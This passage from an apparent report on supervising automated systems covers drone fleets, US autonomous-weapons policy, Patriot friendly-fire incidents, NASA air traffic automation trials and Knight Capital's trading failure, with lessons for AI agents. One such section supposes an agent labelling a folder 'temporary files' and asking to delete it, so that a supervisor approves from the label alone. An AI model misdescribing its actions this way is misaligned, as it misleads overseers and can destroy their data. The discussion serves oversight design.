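*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-risk operations, notes that US civil rules still bar one person from piloting more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Recent tests with more drones have mostly used simulation. In *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced drone pilots managed up to 15 simulated drones inspecting a building. They used a mixed-reality version of the model table and could switch between supervising the fleet and controlling drones manually. The system helped them keep track of the situation and made it clearer which mode of control they were in. The study did not test as many robots as were claimed at Fort Campbell.

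Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) came closer to those numbers in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a study run jointly with the delivery company Wing. Pilots supervised simulated delivery drones in hour-long sessions, with a target of 25 to 30 in the air at once in one session and 80 to 100 in the other. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but the researchers' conclusion that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse is stronger than the evidence supports. Every pilot did the busier session second, after an hour of practice, and the eye-tracking data for that session came from only six pilots, few enough that a real difference could easily go undetected.

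The pilots also had few decisions to make. Software assigned the deliveries and flew the drones, while the pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and decided whether to pause operations. One decision to pause covers the whole fleet, so it takes little more work with many drones than with a few.

Keeping track of individual drones is harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones and asked for the colour of the one that vanished. People were less accurate when the number of drones rose by eight or more from one clip to the next than when it held steady at the same size. After small reductions, they generally rated their workload at least as high as for a steady swarm of that size. The participants gave no orders, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could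 do most of this monitoring.

### From robots to AI agents

Software that splits a request among several AI agents does the dispatcher's job and can make the same mistake. It may assign work to an agent that has misunderstood its instructions, because that agent can look as available as any other. A supervisor who has noticed the problem will want to choose agents by hand. The exercise suggests that choosing by hand takes the most time late in a project, when faults have built up.

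Tactics carry over less well to AI agents. Engineers chose and adjusted a set of tactics before each exercise, so a commander knew roughly what a survey would involve. An instruction in ordinary language has no such fixed meaning, and two AI agents may carry it out differently. One command can start many agents, but somebody still has to review what each of them produces.

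## Weapon release in armed systems

For armed machines, the decision to fire is the one that governments most often promise to leave to humans. That promise can mean that a person approves every shot, or only that a person decided earlier to switch the weapon on. In 2003, the crews of an American missile system could have held fire, but they shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had mistaken for missiles.

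### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems that replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that designers build these weapons in a way that lets the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

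The clause governs how weapons are designed. It doesn't require anyone to approve each shot, and it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. A commander can exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where and when to activate the weapon. The weapon must then complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. This amounts to standing limits backed by escalation. The Department of Defense also requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, the orders on when they may fire.

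The directive never defines "appropriate". It does not set a minimum decision time, list what the operator must know, or limit how many weapons one person may supervise. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping this ambiguity. American delegates had defended the ambiguity at United Nations talks in 2018, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that judgement does not require manual control.

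The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unguided munitions, and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic points out that it binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA or the police. Senior officials must give some autonomous weapons an extra review before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, although their operators have the least time to think.

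The 2023 revision changed little of this. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change", and the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that its wording on human judgement had not changed since 2012. The 2023 text was apparently still in force in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating its definitions because nobody could agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

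### One minute to decide about a Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and ground-launched missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Late on 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched a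 missile that killed both airmen.

The crew could have held fire. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had no sign that the classification might be wrong, because every check that could have given them one had failed.

| What could have identified the Tornado | Why it did not |
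|---|---|
| An encrypted IFF reply | The jet's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which its crew did not know about |
| An unencrypted IFF reply, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Other units' view of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
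| The way the jet was flying | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them |
| A change in its flight path | The crew fired before it happened |

Training made Patriot crews less likely to delay, because the Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises did not focus on recognising false alarms. Waiting also looked dangerous, since a real missile would have hit the battery itself. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command investigated and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

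In April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the Patriot system had classified as a ballistic missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. A second or third approver is a weak safeguard if all the approvers rely on the same kind of classification.

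### Rare errors and frequent mistakes

The error rate depends on whether one divides the two incidents by flights or by firings. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition flights at 41,000. That gives about one error in 20,000 flights, which suggests a very accurate system. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine of them against real missiles. By that count, the error rate was two in 11, or 18 percent.

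Both figures are correct because, when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny rate of misclassification produces a noticeable share of the alarms. A crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know that share, but their training to trust the system fitted the low misclassification rate. The Defense Science Board judged that a largely automatic protocol would be needed under heavy missile attack, but was poorly suited to a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

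Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the crews' trust to decisions other people had made years before. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training did not cover this. Training relied on drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. As engineers added automation over 25 years, the crew's job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, but nobody redesigned the job to match. Operators had to handle whatever the automation could not, although designers had given little thought to what that would be or whether a person could do it.

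British and American reviewers recommended different remedies. The published British recommendations dealt mainly with transponders and coordination between flight planners and airspace controllers. One called for every aircraft to confirm after take-off that its IFF transponder worked. The Defense Science Board also wanted better identification and a shared picture of the airspace, but added a protocol with "more operator oversight and control of major system actions". Hawley's team asked the Army to rethink the operators' role and train more expert crews. Hawley also quotes the board's advice to practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

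More operator control would probably not have saved the Tornado by itself, since the missile crew could already veto the shot. The crew needed better information and some practice in doubting the machine. Hawley similarly writes that "uncritical acquiescence to the automated system's recommendations" is not effective supervisory control. By that standard the crew's veto was close to nominal, even though using it would probably have saved two lives. The same could be said of the 30-second veto in the simulated drone experiment, although those operators were in no danger.

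### One operator and several drones in Ukraine

A Patriot crew judges one track at a time. An operator who sends out several armed drones together must make or delegate four decisions: which area to search, which target to attack, when to release the weapon, and whether to call off the attack.

Ukrainian units and their suppliers choose what to disclose, so there is much less evidence on how the units divide these decisions than an accident inquiry provides. The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) gives one of the more detailed accounts. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. The operator gave the drones a zone to search and the command to engage once they found an enemy position. The drones then worked out among themselves which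 would drop its bomb and when.

In that account, a person chose the area and authorised the attack, while software chose the moment. This resembles the group tactics at Fort Campbell, except that the result is irreversible. The operator approves the attack before the drones reach the target, so if a civilian walks into view afterwards, only an order to abort can protect them. Somebody must be watching to give that order, and the radio link must still work.

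The officer's description is evidence of use, but it comes from one member of one unit. Swarmer's chief executive said the company had tested the software with up to 25 drones, but this is a manufacturer's claim about trials and doesn't show how many drones a soldier can supervise in combat. Neither account shows how often operators refused or called off an attack, so it is impossible to tell how effective their control was.

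Reporting from 2026 adds little detail. An AFP story carried by Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), lists Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East among the conflicts where the use of lethal autonomous weapons is causing alarm, but does not describe who makes which decision.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start work on a possible instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thoni, saying they would "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The parties settled on "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate".

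The wording matters because the parties left open whether the result will be legally binding. Geo News reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any of these three can block a binding text. Thoni expects the work to separate weapons that the law of war already forbids from those that states may keep but should regulate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", but a diplomat who attended thought a binding protocol was still possible.

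Any instrument, binding or not, will need to describe the human role, and the two best-known phrases for it differ in meaning. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued during the talks, urges states to preserve "meaningful human control". The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander who activates a weapon and walks away has exercised judgement, but it is hard to say that the commander still has control.

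### Must a person make the final decision?

Supporters of human control base their case partly on the law. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential to following these rules. On this view, a sensor reading cannot settle whether harm is excessive, because that decision means weighing things that have no common unit, in circumstances nobody fully foresaw. Three days after the Geneva decision, the president of the ICRC (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control.

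In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using a sufficiently autonomous weapon is wrong because nobody can justly be held responsible if it kills unlawfully. He thought it would be unfair to blame a programmer or commander who could neither predict nor control the weapon's choice, and pointless to punish the machine.

Critics of last-second approval argue that it often involves very little judgement. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot incidents alongside three airliners that air-defence crews shot down: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. It questions how much control a person has when automation has shaped almost everything they see. Someone who accepts this criticism could conclude that operators need more time and better information. They could instead conclude, closer to the American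 position, that the judgement that counts is made beforehand, by the people who decide where and how to use the weapon.

The Patriot evidence weakens the simplest arguments both for keeping a person at the console and for relying on judgement made in advance. A person decided to fire at the Tornado, yet nobody could clearly answer for the deaths. Responsibility was spread among the people who wrote the criteria, trained the crew and planned the airspace, and Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules. The overly broad criteria were also a human decision, made calmly and long before the war, and they suited the range of missiles possible worldwide better than the few that Iraq had.

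The disagreement is therefore about whether the people who set limits beforehand can foresee the situations in which the weapon will act. They may foresee nearly all of them for a ship defending itself on the open sea, but are much less likely to in a town, where the people in view change from minute to minute. A decision made on the spot is more useful in a town, if the person has enough time and information to make it.

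### From missile crews to AI agents

Anyone who approves an AI agent's actions from a one-line summary is in a position similar to the Patriot crew's. If an agent labels a folder "temporary files" and asks permission to delete it, the supervisor is judging the label and may never see the files. Asking a colleague to confirm adds little if the colleague reads the same label. Error rates can mislead in the same way, because an agent that is wrong in one action out of 20,000 may still be wrong in a large share of the few deletions it proposes.

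Supervisors of coding agents usually face less time pressure. A Patriot crew that waited risked being killed, whereas a coding agent that waits for an answer usually only delays the work. Designers can make the agent wait by default and let the supervisor open the folder before deciding, an option the crew in Kuwait did not believe they had.

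## Air traffic control

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for an answer the way a coding agent can, so a conflict between two flight paths must be resolved in time. Today, an air traffic controller nearly always decides which aircraft moves. Starting in 2011, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center reported simulations in which software made most of these decisions while qualified controllers supervised it.

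### What a sector controller decides

High-altitude airspace is divided into sectors, each with one radar controller, sometimes helped by an assistant, who is responsible for all the aircraft in it. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes the job in the United States. The controller watches every aircraft, looks for pairs that may come too close, works out mentally how to keep them apart, and radios clearances to each pilot. The controller also decides when aircraft may climb or descend, and hands each one over to the next sector.

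Of the nine kinds of decision, goals stay with the airlines, which file the flight plans. The main limit is the minimum separation between aircraft. In NASA's simulations, two aircraft had "lost separation" if they were less than five nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 800 feet apart vertically at the same time. The controller handles the exceptions, mainly conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will lose separation unless one of them changes course, height or speed.

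Each sector also has an alert value, which US authorities call the monitor alert parameter, that limits how many aircraft may be in the sector at once. The authorities set it below the point where they expect a controller's performance to decline, so it is an official limit on one person's span of control. For the sectors NASA simulated in 2012, the value in use at the time was 18 aircraft. Forecasts that traffic would exceed such limits were a main reason for NASA's research.

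### Software that passes on the large manoeuvres

*Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, reports on four three-hour runs in eight simulated sectors. Traffic was two to three times the usual level, with peaks of more than 60 aircraft in a single sector. Six managers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), all with current radar qualifications, and four retired controllers took turns at the screens.

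The software detected conflicts and, when a loss of separation was three to ten minutes away, calculated a solution. It sent turns of up to 60 degrees, height changes of less than 2,200 feet and speed changes of up to 50 knots directly to the aircraft by data link, without involving the controller. It escalated anything beyond these standing limits to the controller. With less than three minutes left, a second program turned one or both aircraft, and the controller could not switch it off. Controllers still steered aircraft round storms, kept arrivals on schedule and returned aircraft to their routes after a last-minute turn.

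Controllers rated the acceptability of this role at 4.33 out of 5 on average. They also said that spotting an imminent conflict without the software would have been almost impossible, so they could not check whether it had missed one.

The software made most of the decisions about keeping aircraft apart, although controllers sent 69 percent of the 7,296 clearances, or about one a minute in each sector. Of the controllers' clearances, 40 percent were for scheduling, 22 percent were for avoiding weather, and only 8 percent were purely for separation.

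Aircraft lost separation 42 times. Each time, the software had detected the conflict less than three minutes beforehand or not at all. In 69 percent of cases, an aircraft was climbing or descending, which makes its path harder to predict than in level flight. In 22 cases, the last-minute program had ordered a turn that either caused the loss or failed to prevent it. Without a comparison run in which people handled the same traffic unaided, it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the software made the airspace more or less safe.

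After each run, the researchers asked controllers who had found their workload low which tasks they would rather have done themselves. About half wanted no change. The rest most often wanted control of climbs and descents, followed by last-minute conflicts, the two kinds of decision the software handled worst. Some wanted to be able to switch the last-minute program off. Controllers who had found their workload high most often wanted to give away returning aircraft to their routes, followed by rerouting for weather and scheduling, which were routine tasks that filled their time.

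Respondents were less sure about blame. Everyone who answered agreed that a controller who intervenes in a conflict should become responsible for it, but some added conditions. One wrote that responsibility becomes "a VERY grey area" if the computer fails to resolve the conflict and only a minute or two is left, which is Woods's double-bind with little time to act.

### Four levels of automation

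*Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes how the same laboratory compared four levels of automation in August 2012. Five controllers each handled one of five neighbouring sectors near Cleveland and worked six 40-minute runs at each level. Traffic rose with the level of automation.

| Level | Alert value per sector | Aircraft with data link | What the software did about conflicts | Conflicts detected | Losses of separation |
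|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-day | 18 | None | Warned the controller | 390 | 2 |
| Minimum | 22 | 25 percent | Also let the controller test a new route before issuing it | 486 | 6 |
| Moderate | 27 | 50 percent | Also offered a solution on request, and suggested turns at the last minute | 727 | 15 |
| Maximum | 36 | All | Solved conflicts itself within set limits and passed on the rest | 720 | 2 |

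At the maximum level, controllers handled twice today's traffic with no more losses of separation than at the current-day level. They rated their workload just below 2 on a six-point scale, compared with nearly 3 at the other levels. Cabrall and colleagues attribute both losses at the maximum level to faults in the simulation. In one case, a stand-in pilot did not follow a clearance.

At the maximum level, the software also did some of what controllers had asked for in the earlier simulation. It returned aircraft to their routes after a last-minute turn, and controllers could stop it from acting on aircraft they chose. Under the rules, at least, controllers were not accountable for a loss of separation if the software had failed to detect the conflict, warn them or send its last-minute turn.

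### Stopping the software from acting

A controller could stop the software by typing "NU", for "no uplinks", and selecting an aircraft. The software then couldn't send that aircraft anything, not even a routine change of radio frequency, until the controller lifted the block or handed the aircraft over. Hunt, Homola and colleagues found in *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition* that controllers used the command in 51 conflicts, about 7 percent of those the software detected at that level. Experimenters had suggested using it in seven of the 51 conflicts. Two of the five controllers accounted for 40 of the 51.

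In 19 of those 40 conflicts, the controller judged the warning false, blocked the software, and waited. Typically, one aircraft was climbing and would pass through the other's height in time to avoid a conflict. In another 16, the controller changed an aircraft's height. The last-minute program could only turn aircraft, and controllers disliked turns in crowded airspace because one turn can lead to another conflict. Sometimes a controller had already fixed the problem and needed to stop the software from issuing a second instruction while the pilot was still carrying out the first. Both of these controllers also blocked the software at least once because they had nothing else to do. One said "Oh, got something to do!" when a conflict appeared.

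*A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, reports that controllers at the two lowest levels of automation changed an aircraft's height to solve more than 80 percent of the conflicts they acted on. At the maximum level, the software rarely changed height. Its settings also required it to wait until eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation, while controllers usually acted sooner.

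The block was an effective decision by the definition used here. Controllers usually had several minutes, could test an alternative on screen and had the power to impose it, whereas the drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had 30 seconds to veto a strike. The block's effect on safety is unknown because every run at the maximum level included it. Blocking also took up controllers' time, because they had to watch each blocked aircraft personally, for nearly two minutes on average.

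The five controllers used the same software in very different ways. The controller in sector 38 blocked the software most often and was the most likely to move aircraft before the software had started on a solution. "I don't always trust the solutions the computer comes up with," this controller wrote. The controller in sector 49 let the software solve a large share of conflicts and never rated the workload above 2. Cabrall and colleagues call these styles active and passive, and place the other three controllers in between.

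Temperament may explain only part of this difference. Aircraft in sector 49 had more room and spent less time climbing or descending. The controller in sector 59 criticised the software several times but mostly left it alone, perhaps after seeing the sector 49 controller do so in the same room. Each controller stayed in one sector throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the controller from those of the traffic.

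### Why the half-automated level was hardest

Fifteen of the 25 losses of separation happened at the moderate level, although the maximum level had more aircraft and almost as many conflicts. Controllers found the moderate level the least acceptable of the four and rated it unsafe 40 percent of the time.

At this level, controllers were still responsible for every conflict, but could ask the software for a solution and then send it, change it or reject it. In *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, Homola, Morey and colleagues found that controllers asked for a solution in only 22 percent of cases and rejected 54 percent of the 258 solutions they saw. They were more likely to reject a solution if it moved an aircraft without data link, whose clearance they had to read out by radio, or an aircraft that another controller was handling. Even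 so, all five controllers ranked the tool first or second among their tools, and they used it as much at the end as at the start. This may be because they asked for solutions partly to explore the traffic, and then used what they learned to devise their own.

Gomez, Martin and colleagues suggest in *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools* that the moderate level of automation added work without taking any away. Controllers still worked out their own solution to each conflict and also had to assess the software's. Their rankings of the tools for last-minute conflicts fit this explanation, with full automation first, no help second and the software's suggestions last.

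Other explanations are possible. The moderate level had 50 percent more traffic than today, and half the aircraft needed voice instructions while the other half could take them by data link. Controllers had also had little practice with the new tools. They all went through the levels in the same order, so they had more experience by the time they reached the maximum level. In questionnaires after each run, they rated their workload highest at the current-day level, not the moderate one. The results therefore show that this combination of tools, traffic and training worked badly, but not that half-automation always does.

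### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A series of experiments led from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands suggests that controllers who reject a machine's suggestion are not necessarily judging the machine. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, recorded how 16 professional controllers solved conflicts, and later showed them advice that supposedly came from software. Some of it was the controller's own earlier solution, disguised. Controllers accepted this advice more often and more quickly than advice that followed a different strategy, but they still rejected about 25 percent of it.

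*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by the same researchers, looked for the reason and considered whether controllers are inconsistent. Fourteen controllers, nine of them trainees, each solved the same conflict, hidden among other traffic, four times. Whether they counted as consistent depended on the definition. Six always moved the same aircraft first, while seven always arranged for aircraft A to pass behind aircraft B, whichever one they moved. When keeping to any one of four such patterns counted as consistency, ten of the 14 were consistent all four times, and the other four were consistent three times.

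The researchers concluded that inconsistency could plausibly account for the 25 percent. Their method might also have contributed, because some of the "replays" in the first experiment were averages of several solutions and may have missed the feature that mattered to the controller.

Another possibility was that controllers distrust machines. Researchers gave five experienced controllers advice, attributing it sometimes to a colleague and sometimes to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no room for acceptance to differ by source. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice slightly safer and closer to what they would have done, although the two sets were identical. Some also admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with. The experiment therefore did not settle whether controllers are biased against automation.

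*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a larger experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, in which machine learning generated some of the advice. How closely the advice matched a controller's own preferences again affected whether they accepted it. Controllers responded better to mathematically optimised advice when it left about as much space between aircraft as they would have left.

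Rejections can therefore be as hard to interpret as approvals. If people reject a quarter of their own past decisions, some of their rejections of a machine's proposals will be weak evidence about the machine.

### When the machine overrules the controller

A machine already has priority over the controller for one decision. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are within seconds of colliding, their TCAS units coordinate by radio, and one crew hears an order to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out the order without the controller's involvement.

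Before 2002, international rules were unclear about what a pilot should do if the controller and TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, gave opposite instructions. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany, and the controller's instructions again contradicted those from TCAS.

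One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of the conflict warning system and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction and followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

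The controller did not know that the Boeing's TCAS had commanded a descent. His instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. German investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and in 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made the order of priority explicit. Pilots must follow a TCAS command even if the controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

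TCAS has this priority partly because it is fast and partly because it issues commands in pairs, one to each crew. The pair is safe only if both crews comply, so a person who overrules one command makes the other dangerous. The system's authority is also limited to climbing and descending for well under a minute. It relies on measured positions and heights, whereas the Patriot's computer had to classify the object it was tracking.

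### Dividing flights instead of functions

The NASA simulations divided the work by function. For example, software might detect a conflict and a person solve it. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that this arrangement makes the person and the machine work one after the other on the same problem. To judge a proposed solution, a controller may have to repeat the analysis behind it, which can take longer than starting from scratch. As software takes over more functions, the controller is left monitoring, grows bored and loses practice.

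They propose instead to divide the flights, giving the software full control of some aircraft and the controller full control of the others. At first the software would take only simple flights, such as those crossing the sector at a constant height. As it improved, it would take on harder ones, while the controller would still do every part of the job for the remaining flights. Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which manages high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, is developing a system along these lines called ARGOS.

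The difficulty comes when an aircraft the controller is directing conflicts with one the software is directing. One of them has to give way, but the software is unlikely to have information about the controller's plan, and the controller will know less about a flight that the software has been handling.

NASA's results suggest how often the software and the controller might have to share a conflict. Mercer, Homola and colleagues wondered whether the moderate level would have gone better if the software had taken charge of the aircraft with data link and left the rest to the controller. At that level, 54 percent of the conflicts controllers saw were between one aircraft with data link and one without, so more than half would have been shared. Dividing aircraft by the difficulty of the flight might leave fewer shared conflicts, since level flights on separate routes seldom meet.

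In a first trial, six working controllers received a ready-made division of flights, which they could change at any time. They found the system acceptable after some experience with it, but almost all changed the initial division. De Rooij and colleagues conclude that the assignment should stay flexible or take account of how flights interact, and add that the software's limited abilities and poor feedback also contributed to the changes. The trial was too small to show whether dividing flights is safer than dividing functions, but it suggests that assigning aircraft would become one of the controller's main decisions. A controller who can take back any flight also has a reason to watch all of them, which would restore some of the monitoring the proposal is meant to remove.

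### One supervisor for several aircraft

Air traffic controllers have always handled many aircraft at once, but each aircraft has had its own pilots. Operators of pilotless aircraft want one person to do the pilot's job for several aircraft at once. In 2026, Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, tested making one supervisor on the ground responsible for three aircraft.

Three aircraft per supervisor is few compared with a controller's 18, or with the target of up to 100 delivery drones per pilot in the Oregon State and Wing study. But a controller is mainly responsible for keeping aircraft apart, whereas an air taxi supervisor takes over a pilot's responsibility for the flight itself, with passengers on board. The aircraft are also likely to need the most attention at the same time. A thunderstorm over a city could force all three to divert at once, just as controllers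 are giving each of them new instructions. A ratio that works on a calm day is therefore a poor guide to the staffing needed on a bad one, when the supervisor's decisions matter most.

### From aircraft to AI agents

Limits on the size of an action worked in the NASA simulations because degrees, feet and knots are a fair measure of how disruptive a manoeuvre is. Software work has no equally good measure. A limit on the number of lines changed would escalate the harmless renaming of a variable in a thousand places but allow a one-line change that locks every customer out.

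The trouble at the moderate level may carry over more directly. A developer does extra work when they ask an agent for a solution, work out another to compare it with, and then choose between them. Giving each agent a whole task avoids this, but only if the tasks are separate. When an agent and a developer both need to change the same file, they are like two aircraft under different control, and somebody has to decide in advance whose change takes priority.

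## Automated trading

Trading software can send hundreds of orders in a second, whereas an air traffic controller usually has several minutes to deal with a conflict. People therefore make most of their trading decisions before the software starts and keep the power to stop it. At Knight Capital in 2012, the software traded by mistake for 45 minutes before anyone managed to stop it. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader confirmed a sale more than 3,000 times larger than intended.

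### From a trader's instruction to the exchange

Suppose a trader at a bank wants to sell $58 million of European shares across more than 300 companies. The trader types the instruction into an order management system, which checks it against preset limits. Some limits are hard blocks, which the trader cannot override, and others are soft blocks, which produce a warning the trader can dismiss.

Orders that pass these checks go to an algorithm the trader has chosen. A common type aims for the day's average price. It divides each large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, sized to match the share's usual trading volume at that time of day. More automatic checks at this stage can suspend an order if, for example, the share's price has moved too far. A program called a router then sends each child order to an exchange, whose computers match it with a buyer. *Final Notice* (2024), in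 which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup's London trading firm, describes this process.

The trader can approve the parent order, but nobody could approve all the child orders. In May 2021 a fault at the same firm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, according to *Final Notice* (2024), a parallel decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks. At one second per order, a person would need ten minutes to approve one second's output. Normal trading is slower, but prices can still change while someone is reading an order.

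Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they are sent. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) still counts this as algorithmic trading, because software has chosen details such as the timing, price or quantity.

### Decisions that stay with people

People still choose the strategy, including goals and plans. They set limits on order sizes and on the firm's positions and losses, and they authorise new code. Once trading starts, their main decision is whether to switch a system off. Software handles the routine steps and deals with many exceptions by blocking or suspending orders.

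Exchanges make some decisions themselves. Their circuit breakers automatically pause trading when a price moves too far. EU rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, require live monitoring to produce an alert within five seconds. Exchange officials can also cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices. The firm that made the mistake cannot cancel them, because the people on the other side of the trades may have done nothing wrong.

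### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was a broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case, traces the accident to code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, and did not retest it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure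 required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but did not pass that to the router. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

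Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

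Technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in 74 it had sold. It lost more than $460 million on them, about $10 million per minute of trading. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

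### Stopping without knowing the cause

Several human decisions failed at Knight. The SEC points out that a second technician could have caught the faulty release. Knight had set a position limit but had not made it binding on the software. The failure to stop the trading is harder to explain, because staff could see that something was wrong and could have disconnected the router.

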